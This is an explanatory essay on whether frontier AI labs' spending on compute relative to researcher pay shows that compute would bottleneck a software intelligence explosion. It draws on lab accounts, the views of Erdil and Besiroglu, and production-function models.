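# Compute spending versus researcher pay at frontier AI labs

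## What is being compared, and what argument rests on it?

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable AI models of their day. They spend more on computing power, or "compute", than on staff. Compute is time on specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), in data centres that the labs own or rent. Some people take this spending gap as evidence that progress in AI research depends on compute at least as much as on thinking. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who study the economics of AI, hold that view of progress. It matters for estimating how fast AI could advance once AI systems do most of the research.

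### What a lab buys

Research compute is the computing power used to develop models. It covers experiments, generating training data, and training runs, including the final run that produces the model the lab releases. Inference compute is the computing power used to run finished models for paying customers or the lab's own staff.

The final training run takes less than half of research compute spending, though it gets most of the attention. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, draws on the stock-market listings of two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai. It describes a long exploration before the final run, in which companies run experiments at many sizes.

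Researchers need those experiments because they can seldom predict from theory whether a change to a model will help. They train one version with the change and one without, and compare. A small test uses little compute but can mislead, because some changes save more compute the larger the training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with the researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson, adds "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each input. A lab that tested such an idea only on small models might discard it. A researcher with twenty promising ideas and compute for two large tests therefore has to guess how well the other eighteen would work at large scale.

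Researchers provide a lab with cognitive labor, which includes proposing ideas, designing tests, writing code, and interpreting results. AI systems can provide this labor too, and the lab then pays for it through inference compute instead of wages. This already makes the distinction between compute spending and researcher pay less clear.

### Why it matters which input runs short

Suppose AI systems could do all of a lab's cognitive labor. They would look for ways to run copies of themselves more cheaply, and each saving would let the lab run more copies on the same chips. More copies would find more savings. Experiments would get cheaper as well, so the same research compute would buy more of them. If every round of improvement made the next one come sooner, the result would be a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software ever faster without needing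 more hardware. (Erdil calls it a "software-only singularity".)

Forethought studies such a loop because it would be faster and harder to govern than growth that has to wait for new chips and factories. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects automated AI research to produce as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) names two influential forecasts built on recursive self-improvement, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and identifies compute as the point of dispute.

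The dispute is about what happens when cognitive labor grows enormously and compute stays fixed. A million AI researchers sharing the same stock of chips might still have to wait for experiments to finish. In that case compute and cognitive labor are complements, and the feedback loop of AI improving AI dies out. Alternatively, the researchers might choose their experiments so well, and learn so much from small ones, that the lack of extra chips barely slows them. Then the two inputs are substitutes, and the loop could continue for much longer.

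### The case from the 2025 interview

Erdil and Besiroglu worked together at Epoch AI, which Besiroglu co-founded, and then left to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Both are now at Google DeepMind. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, reported talks over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. The Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), relayed a report that Google had hired the team and that Besiroglu had been at DeepMind since August. Their fullest joint statement on compute comes from an April 2025 interview with Patel, who was an investor in Mechanize.

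They started from Besiroglu's rough estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in about ten years. He said AI had gained one major ability, such as game playing, fluent language or abstract reasoning, for every three orders of magnitude. He thought compute could grow by perhaps three or four more before building it took a sizable share of world output. At the old rate, that would add about one more ability, but both men thought automating all remote work would require several. Erdil expected an AI that could do literally everything a remote worker does around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it somewhat earlier.

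Patel then asked them what was wrong with the feedback loop argument. Besiroglu accepted the logic but had doubts about the numbers. Economists who study research find that past discoveries make later researchers more productive, but that the easy discoveries are made first, leaving harder ones for later. Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated the balance between these effects for several kinds of software, including programs for logic and optimisation problems, computer vision and language modelling. Even if cognitive labor is the only input, the estimates left it unclear whether progress would accelerate or merely stay exponential.

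Besiroglu thought compute was also an input to software progress, partly because software has tended to improve about as fast as hardware. Traditional software gained roughly 30% a year, close to Moore's law (the long-run growth in the number of transistors on a chip). AI software did the same until the deep learning era, when it sped up just as training compute did. This is thin evidence, because any two things that grow exponentially will look related, and 30% a year means a doubling every 2.6 years, compared with the two years usually given for Moore's law. The simultaneous speed-up in AI is more interesting, though the field also gained a lot of money and talent in the same years.

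Besiroglu also observed that new algorithms and architectures tend to come from labs with many GPUs, and much less from universities and small institutes. But Epoch AI judges that these labs probably also have the best talent, partly because they can outbid everyone else for it, so we cannot tell from where an invention was made whether compute or talent produced it.

The third observation concerned the inventions themselves. The transformer was a way to exploit parallel computing. FlashAttention computes a central step of the transformer more efficiently on GPUs, and labs can use the Chinchilla scaling law to decide how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. Besiroglu took these as signs that compute mattered most. They can also be read the other way, because in each case researchers' ideas got more out of the same chips, and a software intelligence explosion would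 depend on gains of that sort.

### Patel's objection and the answer

Patel doubted that progress had risen alongside compute because of it. If compute were decisive, the lab with the most should win, but several times it had not. OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind early on, even though OpenAI's founders had worried in emails about how much more compute Google had. Anthropic had since done something similar to OpenAI. Patel argued that a company with less compute and "a more coherent vision" could beat one with more compute.

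Erdil replied that complementarity runs in both directions. If research needs both compute and cognitive labor, a shortage of either can hold a lab back, and a badly run lab will waste its chips. I think this answers the objection, but it also means that the history of which lab beat which is no longer evidence for compute, because a theory in which either input can be the bottleneck fits a poorer lab's win and a richer lab's win equally well.

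Patel also suggested asking the people who do the work. Kokotajlo had asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with one-thirtieth of their compute, and by Patel's account they expected about a third of their normal progress. A moment later Patel gave different figures, a loss of one third of progress with a tenth of the compute. On the first version, each tenfold cut in compute roughly halves progress, assuming every such cut has the same proportional effect. Compute would then be a mild bottleneck.

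Neither guest trusted such answers. Besiroglu said that researchers overrate the role of ideas because reviewers like stories about elegant insights. Erdil gave a better reason, which was that a researcher who imagines having one-thirtieth of the compute assumes that everyone else keeps theirs, and so still benefits from their discoveries. Nobody has seen what happens when the whole industry has one-thirtieth of the compute, or when cognitive labor grows a thousandfold on the same chips. Besiroglu called the data on the question "really quite poor". He knew of labs that had given teams different mixtures of staff and compute, but as far as he knew they had published none of the results, and he expected even those to be of little help in predicting the effects of such extreme mixtures.

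So both sides were arguing largely from intuition, though Erdil and Besiroglu themselves set a higher standard. Later in the interview, they complained that economists who expect bottlenecks to prevent explosive growth in the wider economy never put a number on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are complements if it is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Erdil and Besiroglu argued against these economists that if output is the product of its inputs (an elasticity of exactly 1), raising one input while the other stays fixed still raises output without limit, though less efficiently. For compute to stop a software intelligence explosion by itself, the elasticity in AI research has to be below 1, and showing that compute is important isn't enough to establish this.

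### How sure Erdil was

In the same month, Erdil (2025) wrote the argument down in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, and he thought a software-only singularity was unlikely for three reasons. First, a researcher's job is messier than writing code and reasoning about results, so it may be no easier to automate than other remote work. Second, AI research needs experimental compute and data as well as cognitive labor, so if only the labor multiplied, shortages of the other two would limit progress. Third, the most important software advances seem to take a lot of compute to discover and to work only at large scale, so software progress might slow down if the growth of compute did.

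Erdil then wrote that these arguments were "not very strong". He thought that if they failed, a software-only singularity was about as likely as not. He gave a roughly 10% overall chance that, at some time in the next decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the world's stock of compute no more than doubled. Together, these figures imply that he gave the arguments about a one-in-five chance of failing, though he did not state this himself. He therefore trusted them a fair amount despite calling them weak. He also said that the key question, how far cognitive labor and compute complement each other, had no answer yet.

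The 20-year figure also depended on compute for a reason unrelated to experiments. Erdil expected AI to overtake human work in economic importance only when the world's inference compute exceeded the computing power of all human brains. At the chip prices he projected for the mid-2040s, spending $10 trillion a year would buy 10^26 operations per second, about ten times his estimate for all of humanity. This argument concerns the compute needed to run AI workers, so it could be right even if research compute were no bottleneck, and a lab's research budget is not evidence for or against it.

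### Where the spending ratio comes in

The spending argument is attributed to Erdil and Besiroglu, but neither the essay nor the exchange about the intelligence explosion compares what labs spend on compute with what they spend on researchers. Although the argument suits their position, it is separate from the case they made there, which rests on growth rates, where inventions come from and what the inventions were.

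The argument is appealing because the evidence in the interview was indirect, while budgets are actual figures chosen by people with money at stake. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* finds that Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai each spend more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined. According to the argument, labs would not pay more for compute than for researchers unless compute contributed at least as much to progress, so a large increase in cognitive labor without more compute would soon stop helping.

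### Erdil's position in November 2026

AI improved a great deal over the next year and a half, and Erdil's forecasts changed. Erdil debated Kokotajlo on 27 November 2026, and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes how their forecasts differ. Erdil gives around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

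In the discussion itself, Erdil gave a 10 to 20% chance, within three years, of a loop that might deliver about ten years of progress in six months. The 2025 estimate was 10% over ten years for a milder event. Spread evenly over the years, the estimate rose from about 1% a year to between 3% and 7%. In 2025 Besiroglu had also said that seeing an AI finish an arbitrary new game from the online store Steam, without guides to learn from, would be a substantial update. Erdil now expects AI that can beat any game on Steam by the end of 2027, which is another sign that expectations have moved.

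The disagreement still rests on the compute argument, though in a weaker form. When asked why he differs from Kokotajlo, Erdil first named the software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which better AIs would keep improving AI research over many orders of magnitude with fixed compute and a roughly fixed amount of real data. In 2025 he said that bottlenecks would probably limit this loop. In 2026 he said that the evidence is "not sufficient to give high credence" to it. His newer position puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, but better evidence, including any from the labs' accounts, could still support either side.

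## How much do the labs spend on compute and on people?

The labs with usable accounts spend more on compute than on staff, but how much more depends on what one counts. The compute-to-pay ratio, a lab's spending on compute divided by its spending on staff, ranges from about 1 to more than 8. The best figures come from documents that MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic published to sell shares. MiniMax and Z.ai listed in January 2026, and Anthropic filed publicly in October. OpenAI's figures come from leaks.

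### OpenAI

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including $5 billion on research and $1.8 billion on inference. The estimate is based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a forecast. The documents listed $3 billion for training and another $1 billion for research compute "amortized" (spread) over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, and so estimated that OpenAI spent $2 billion on this research compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's later comparison with the Chinese labs.

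OpenAI's audited accounts show research and development (R&D) expenses of $7.81 billion for 2024, according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Subtracting $5 billion of research compute leaves about $2.8 billion for research staff and other research needs, such as data and software. The ratio of research compute to that remainder is 1.8, and the ratio to pay alone must be higher. This assumes that the accounts recorded the research compute in full. If they spread it over two years, as the investor documents did, the remainder could be $3.8 billion and the ratio 1.3.

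The ratio would be far higher if it counted only cash salaries. American accounting rules treat stock-based compensation (pay in shares) as an expense even though no cash leaves the company, so the $2.8 billion includes the shares OpenAI gave its research staff. If the whole $2.8 billion was pay and about a third of it was cash, as at Anthropic in 2026, cash pay would be about $1 billion and the ratio would be about 5 instead of 1.8.

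OpenAI's R&D expenses rose to $19.18 billion in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft. Zitron thinks the Microsoft payments were most likely the cost of training models, and TechSpot also connects them with training and infrastructure. If they were all for compute, OpenAI spent about 1.2 times as much on compute as on the remaining $8.59 billion of R&D. That looks like a low estimate of the ratio, because the $8.59 billion includes any research compute that OpenAI bought from other suppliers. Neither article gives a figure for staff or stock-based compensation.

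Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) supports a lower estimate of research compute. It reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference. That implies about $17 billion for compute in 2025, including a little over $8 billion for research, which is less than OpenAI paid Microsoft alone under R&D. Either one of the figures is inaccurate or the two sources separate research from inference differently. By the lower estimate, research compute would be only about 0.8 times the rest of the R&D budget, though it could still exceed research pay.

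The total is less ambiguous. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025 across all categories, just over half of its $34 billion in costs.

### Anthropic

Using press reports, Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research compute, $2.7 billion for inference compute, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Only the research compute cost was reported directly. Epoch AI calculated the inference cost from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue, and the figure for staff and everything else by subtracting the compute costs from an estimated total.

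Anthropic's own figures have since replaced most of these estimates. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) cites Reuters' report on a draft of the company's share prospectus, which put 2025 operating expenses at $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. Epoch AI's compute estimate of $6.8 billion was close, but other costs were $5.3 billion, not $2.9 billion. Stock-based compensation may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI meant to include it, but calculated total spending from a forecast of EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization), and companies often exclude stock-based pay from the version they show investors. The corrected figures lower the ratio of all compute to all other costs from 2.3 to 1.4.

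Anthropic reported compute and staff costs separately for the first half of 2026, which allows a cleaner comparison. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent $3.152 billion on personnel, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Anthropic therefore spent about 2.8 times as much on compute as on staff, counting all compute, all staff and pay in shares.

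Compute and staff costs together make up about 70% of the half-year's $17 billion in operating expenses (revenue plus the operating loss), so other costs were larger than staff costs. The 2025 figures for both companies may therefore overstate pay, because they use all spending other than compute as a stand-in for it. Compute's share of Anthropic's operating expenses fell from roughly 70% in 2024 to about 58% in 2025 and 53% in the first half of 2026.

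Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), citing Business Insider, reports that this includes wages, bonuses, benefits, payroll taxes and $1.1 billion of stock-based compensation. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the average at $106,920 per employee per month. Without stock-based compensation, it would be about $38,000. Both averages cover the whole company of about 5,300 people, not just its researchers.

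Press coverage of the third quarter doesn't give Anthropic's total compute spending, but it provides enough figures to estimate a range. The company said it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That alone is 2.9 times the staff bill. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports total operating expenses of $17.5 billion, including $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Subtracting those charges and the staff bill leaves at most $13.8 billion for compute, or about 8 times the staff bill.

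A ratio near 6 seems plausible. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter and that total operating expenses then rose by $6.9 billion. If compute made up all of the rise apart from the donation charges, it reached about $10.5 billion. Part of the increase reflects higher prices, though, since Anthropic reported that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its longer contracts. A lab's ratio can rise because chips have become more expensive, even if its researchers don't get any more of them.

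### MiniMax and Z.ai

The two Chinese labs are far smaller, but Epoch AI could take both research compute and staff costs from their listing documents. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, a ratio of 3.0. Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of the year, a ratio of 2.5. The staff costs cover all employees and include pay in shares.

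Counting inference as part of compute hardly changes the ratio for Z.ai, which spent only $9 million on it, but raises the ratio to 3.8 for MiniMax, which spent $38 million. Revenue in these periods was $53 million at MiniMax and $27 million at Z.ai, far below their costs, so their budgets are mostly for research, which is no longer true of Anthropic's.

Z.ai's research compute figure covers only services bought from other companies and omits the hardware it owns, so its true ratio of compute spending to pay is higher. MiniMax supposedly spent $142 million on compute, but Epoch AI's analysis of training runs gives $141 million for a period that includes one more quarter. The two figures can't both be exact, because the total for the longer period can't be smaller.

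### Estimates for individual models

Before any lab published accounts, researchers had to estimate these costs themselves. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. It found that R&D staff, including their equity (pay in shares), made up 29% to 49% of the cost of each model. Hardware and energy made up the rest, which gives a compute-to-pay ratio of 1.0 to 2.4.

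The study estimated staff costs by counting the contributors named in each model's paper, estimating how much of their time each spent on the model, and multiplying by typical pay and the length of the project. The pay data came from two websites that collect technology industry salaries. Base salaries varied little, but the estimates for equity ranged from $35,000 to $490,000 a year. Leaving equity out lowered the staff share to 19–33% or 21–33% (the study gives both ranges) and raised the ratio of compute to staff costs to between 2.0 and about 4.

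Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, which the researchers considered unusual. Google makes its own chips, so it gets them cheaply, and the model's paper named 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4. The staff share barely changed from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although the number of contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million.

These estimates probably undercount compute by today's standards. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run, whereas OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was about ten times what it spent on final runs. The two multiples are not fully comparable, because a year's research compute also covers work on later models and on models that the lab never releases. Both compute and pay have grown a great deal since the study, which used a median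 of $330,000 for a researcher's yearly pay, about a quarter of Anthropic's recent average for all its staff.

### The ratios compared

The table lists the main ratios and what each one includes. Where the third column includes costs other than pay, the ratio of compute spending to pay alone would be higher.

| Lab and period | Compute counted | Divided by | Ratio | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
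| OpenAI, 2024 | Research compute, $5 billion | Rest of R&D expenses, $2.8 billion, stock included | 1.8 | Epoch AI, Zitron |
| OpenAI, 2025 | R&D payments to Microsoft, $10.59 billion | Rest of R&D expenses, $8.59 billion, stock included | 1.2 | Zitron |
| Anthropic, 2025, early estimate | Research compute, $4.1 billion | All costs except compute, $2.9 billion, stock uncertain | 1.4 | Epoch AI |
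| Anthropic, 2025, company's figures | All compute and infrastructure, $7.33 billion | All other operating expenses, $5.3 billion, stock included | 1.4 | Dina |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | All compute and infrastructure, $8.945 billion | All staff, $3.152 billion, stock included | 2.8 | EconoTimes, EconoTimes |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Short-term compute only, $5.0 billion | All staff, $1.7 billion, stock included | 2.9 | Rijo, 杨 |
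| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Short-term compute only, $5.0 billion | All staff, $0.6 billion, cash only | 8.3 | Rijo, 杨 |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | Research compute, $142 million | All staff, $48 million, stock included | 3.0 | Epoch AI |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | Research compute from outside suppliers, $183 million | All staff, $72 million, stock included | 2.5 | Epoch AI |
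| Four models, GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra | Hardware and energy for development | R&D staff, equity included | 1.0 to 2.4 | Cottier and colleagues |

Google DeepMind is absent because it shares its parent company's chips. In its explorer, Epoch AI estimates that the lab was using the equivalent of 1.0 to 2.5 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, at the end of 2025. The quantity of compute alone is so uncertain that any spending ratio would be a guess.

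### Which compute, which staff, which pay

An argument about research should count research compute, but Anthropic's largest figures also include the compute that serves customers. The company's revenue gives a hint of the split. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. Unless Anthropic was serving paying customers at a loss, they used at most 40% of that compute. By the second quarter of 2026 it spent only 48 cents per dollar of revenue, so this reasoning no longer sets a limit, and customers could have used most of the compute. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, quotes Anthropic telling investors that demand for advanced AI will be "limited principally by the availability of compute".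 The shortage Anthropic describes is of compute for customers at least as much as for experiments.

Counting only final training runs as research compute can also mislead. OpenAI spent about $500 million on those runs in 2024, so a reader might conclude that it spent more on researchers than on compute.

Staff costs raise the same problem, because a lab's payroll also covers sales, legal and administrative staff. Excluding their pay raises the ratio of compute to staff costs, while excluding inference compute lowers it. If half of Anthropic's compute and half of its staff costs in the first half of 2026 went to research, the ratio would still be 2.8. If research accounted for half of the compute but three quarters of the staff costs, the ratio would be 1.9. The overall ratio is therefore close to the research ratio only if research's shares of compute and staff costs happen to be similar.

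Whether pay includes shares makes the largest difference to the ratio of compute spending to pay. For the first half of 2026, Tully reports an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, which excludes equity pay and some other charges, while the ordinary accounts show a loss of $693 million. Equity pay was therefore at most the $2.3 billion difference, and cash pay was at least about $0.8 billion. The ratio for that half-year is 2.8 if shares are counted as pay and could be as high as 11 if they are not.

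If the ratio is meant to show what a lab gives up to get its researchers, it makes more sense to include shares, since granting them leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the company. Cash-only ratios greatly understate what people cost. Even the recorded expense can be too low, because accountants usually fix the value of a share grant on the day the company makes it. An employee who joined before Anthropic's value rose sharply may have received far more than the accounts show.

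Estimates of compute spending also depend on how the compute is priced. Cottier and colleagues found that final training runs cost about twice as much, on average, when valued at cloud rental prices as when the purchase price of the hardware is spread over its useful life. They estimate that all the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost around $800 million to buy, but that the final run used up only $40 million of its value. Anthropic has mostly rented its compute, with capital spending of just $482 million in the first half of 2026, though Tully reports that it has begun to buy chips for some data centres. As it buys more, its yearly compute expense will become a less reliable guide to what it paid for compute that year.

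Epoch AI's breakdown and the press reports on OpenAI and Anthropic don't separate researchers' pay from other staff costs. They also don't separate the compute used for experiments from the compute used to run AI systems that do research work in place of staff.

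## Does a high compute share show that compute is the bottleneck?

If labs spend their money well, a high compute share shows that 1% more compute would help research more than 1% more labor. It does not show that research would stall if cognitive labor grew a thousandfold on the same chips, which is what matters for a software intelligence explosion. The inference from spending to bottleneck has four steps:

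1. A lab spends each dollar where it adds most to research.
2. An input's cost share (its fraction of the research budget) therefore equals its output elasticity, which is the percentage rise in research output from a 1% rise in that input alone.
3. Compute has a larger cost share than labor, as most of the labs' figures suggest.
4. So extra compute matters more than extra labor, and labor alone can't take progress very far.

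### From spending to elasticity

Suppose a lab spends $75 million of a $100 million research budget on compute and $25 million on staff. If this is the best split, an extra dollar adds the same amount of research whether it goes to compute or pay, because otherwise the lab could do more research by moving money from one to the other. A 1% increase in compute costs $750,000 and a 1% increase in labor costs $250,000, so the increase in compute adds three times as much research.

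In symbols, let Y be research output, C the amount of compute at price p, and L the amount of labor at price w. If one more dollar adds the same output k on either input, one more unit of compute adds kp and one more unit of labor adds kw. The elasticity of output with respect to compute is then kp × C/Y, and with respect to labor it is kw × L/Y. Dividing one by the other gives:

elasticity for compute ÷ elasticity for labor = pC ÷ wL

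The right-hand side is the compute-to-pay ratio, counting only research compute and research staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. The elasticities then add up to 1, and each equals its input's cost share.

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) estimated elasticities from published computer vision models and used them to calculate what share of its spending a lab in a competitive industry should put into compute. In their pooled data, 1% more compute went with about 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human capital (researchers, weighted by skill) with 0.28% to 0.30%. Across all their estimates, the best share for compute was 29% to 44%. Researchers therefore mattered more than compute in that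 study, and compute's share of spending at today's frontier labs is well above that range. The data end in 2021 and cover only two vision tasks, so the gap could mean that research has changed since then or that labs overspend on compute.

People who expect an intelligence explosion make the same inference. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets the elasticity for cognitive labor at 0.7 because labor makes up about 70% of R&D spending in American statistics. In its formula, a hundredfold increase in cognitive labor multiplies research effort by about 25. If labor's share were 25%, as in the example above, the same increase would multiply it by only about 3. With either share, the formula assumes there is no hard limit, because it multiplies the two inputs together.

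### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

People may call compute the bottleneck because a small percentage increase in it would raise output a lot. The size of this effect is the output elasticity, which the spending ratio measures if the lab divides its budget well.

People who call an input a bottleneck may instead mean that one more unit of it is worth a high price. An input can be a bottleneck in this sense while taking up little of the budget. According to The Information, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2025 that high pay for the best researchers was "still quite small compared to the overall investment" in data centers. If one person could make $100 billion of data centers 1% more useful, that person would be worth $1 billion to the company. You can't tell from a spending ratio how much one more unit is worth, because total spending is price times quantity, and a few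 highly paid people can cost as much as many lower-paid ones.

The last meaning is a ceiling on output that no amount of the other input can raise. Yeast is a tiny share of a bakery's costs, far smaller than flour, but if the supply of yeast is fixed, buying more flour will soon stop producing more bread. A software intelligence explosion depends on whether there is such a ceiling. Erdil asked in the 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview how many orders of magnitude software could improve before compute became the limit. We can't answer that from today's cost shares alone, because they describe only the effects of small changes to the current mix of inputs.

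### The same ratio with three different outcomes

Economists often study ceilings with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [aC^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here a is the weight on compute, and r determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). The inputs are complements when r is below 0 and substitutes when r is between 0 and 1. As r approaches 0, the function becomes C^a × L^(1 − a).

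For a lab that minimizes its costs, compute's cost share is:

aC^r ÷ [aC^r + (1 − a)L^r]

If we measure C and L as multiples of today's amounts, both start at 1. Since 1 to any power is 1, compute's share of the cost is a. A lab that spends 75% of its research budget on compute therefore has a = 0.75, and r could have any value.

If cognitive labor grows tenfold while compute stays fixed, and r = −0.4, then L^r is 10^−0.4, or about 0.40. The expression in brackets is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.85. Raising it to the power 1/r, which is −2.5, gives 1.50, so research output rises by half. As labor grows without limit, L^r approaches zero and output approaches 0.75^−2.5, or 2.05 times today's level. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

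| Cognitive labor, with compute fixed | Output if r = −0.4 (elasticity of substitution 0.71) | Output if r approaches 0 (elasticity 1) | Output if r = 0.4 (elasticity 1.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more | 1.02 times | 1.02 times | 1.02 times |
| 10 times | 1.50 times | 1.78 times | 2.23 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.95 times | 5.6 times | 48 times |
| Unlimited | 2.05 times | No ceiling | No ceiling |

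The lab's accounts would look the same today in all three cases. A 10% increase in labor would raise output by about 2.4% in each, so ordinary hiring would hardly help distinguish them. With a thousandfold increase in labor, output would less than double in one case and grow 48-fold in another.

The ratio is informative if we have some other reason to think r is below 0. The ceiling on output is then a^(1/r), so a higher compute share means a lower ceiling. With equal spending on the two inputs and r = −0.4, tenfold labor would raise output 2.45 times, and the ceiling would be 5.66 times current output. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives equal weights to compute and labor, and finds that this value of r, taken from a study of manufacturing, would cap progress at about six times today's pace. If compute really takes 75% of research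 budgets, the ceiling falls to 2.05, so the cap should be about twice today's pace. I think this is a skeptic's best use of the ratio, but it requires a separate estimate of r.

Changes in the cost share could help provide one. In the 75% example, if labor became ten times as plentiful and each input's price adjusted to match what an extra unit of it adds, compute's share would rise to 88% if r = −0.4 and fall to 54% if r = 0.4. A single year's accounts can't show such a change. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tries to estimate substitution from four labs' past choices and gets opposite answers from two versions of its model.

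### Does pay match what researchers add?

The inference also assumes that labs can hire as much labor as they want at the going wage, but top researchers are too scarce for that. Fortune (2025) cites industry insiders who estimate that there are fewer than 1,000 top AI research scientists worldwide. To hire one more, a lab may have to offer a higher salary and then raise the pay of similar researchers it already employs. The hire then costs the lab more than the new salary, so the lab stops hiring even though another researcher would add more value than they would earn. In that case, labor's cost share understates its output elasticity.

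How much underpayment matters depends on the ratio of compute spending to researcher pay. If a lab spends three times as much on research compute as on researchers, the researchers would have to add value worth three times what they cost for the compute and researcher elasticities to be equal. Underpayment on that scale is possible for a few stars but harder to believe for a whole research staff. If the ratio is only 1.2, as in one of the OpenAI comparisons, researchers would need to add value worth just 20% more than their pay.

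Bidding wars for researchers can cause the opposite error. When Meta built a new AI lab in 2025, it reportedly offered packages worth up to $300 million over four years. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* notes that a Meta spokesman called such reports false, but also that OpenAI raised pay after losing staff to Meta. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) cites a report of one offer worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. A lab may offer part of this money just to keep someone away from a competitor, which does nothing for the lab's research. Pay would then overstate what labor adds, and compute would matter even more than the ratio suggests.

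The offers are a poor guide to what Meta paid, though. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, turned down the $1.5 billion package, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which relays a report from The Wall Street Journal. The full sum depended on top bonuses and exceptional growth in the share price. Tulloch joined Meta months later for undisclosed pay and announced his departure in September 2026. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had waited until Meta launched its Muse models and assistant.

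Another prominent recruit, Jiahui Yu, left Meta in August 2026 after 14 months to start a company. By then Yu's team had released a reasoning model, an image generator and a video generator, according to 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026). Meta's hiring did produce new models, but nobody knows what the company would have built with the same chips and lower-paid staff.

Money isn't the only thing that attracts researchers. Fortune reports that several turned Meta down for OpenAI and Anthropic, and The Information reports that Zuckerberg presented Meta's large supply of compute per researcher as a reason to join. A lab may therefore buy some of its compute partly to recruit people. The lab would record the whole cost as compute, even though some of it helps attract researchers, as pay does.

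### Compute that labs order early and can use elsewhere

Labs can't adjust their compute from month to month, though the simple argument requires that they can. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that buyers sign contracts for most compute well before it is built. This year's spending therefore partly reflects old forecasts. A lab that ordered more compute than its customers needed might use the spare chips for experiments that it would never have paid for separately.

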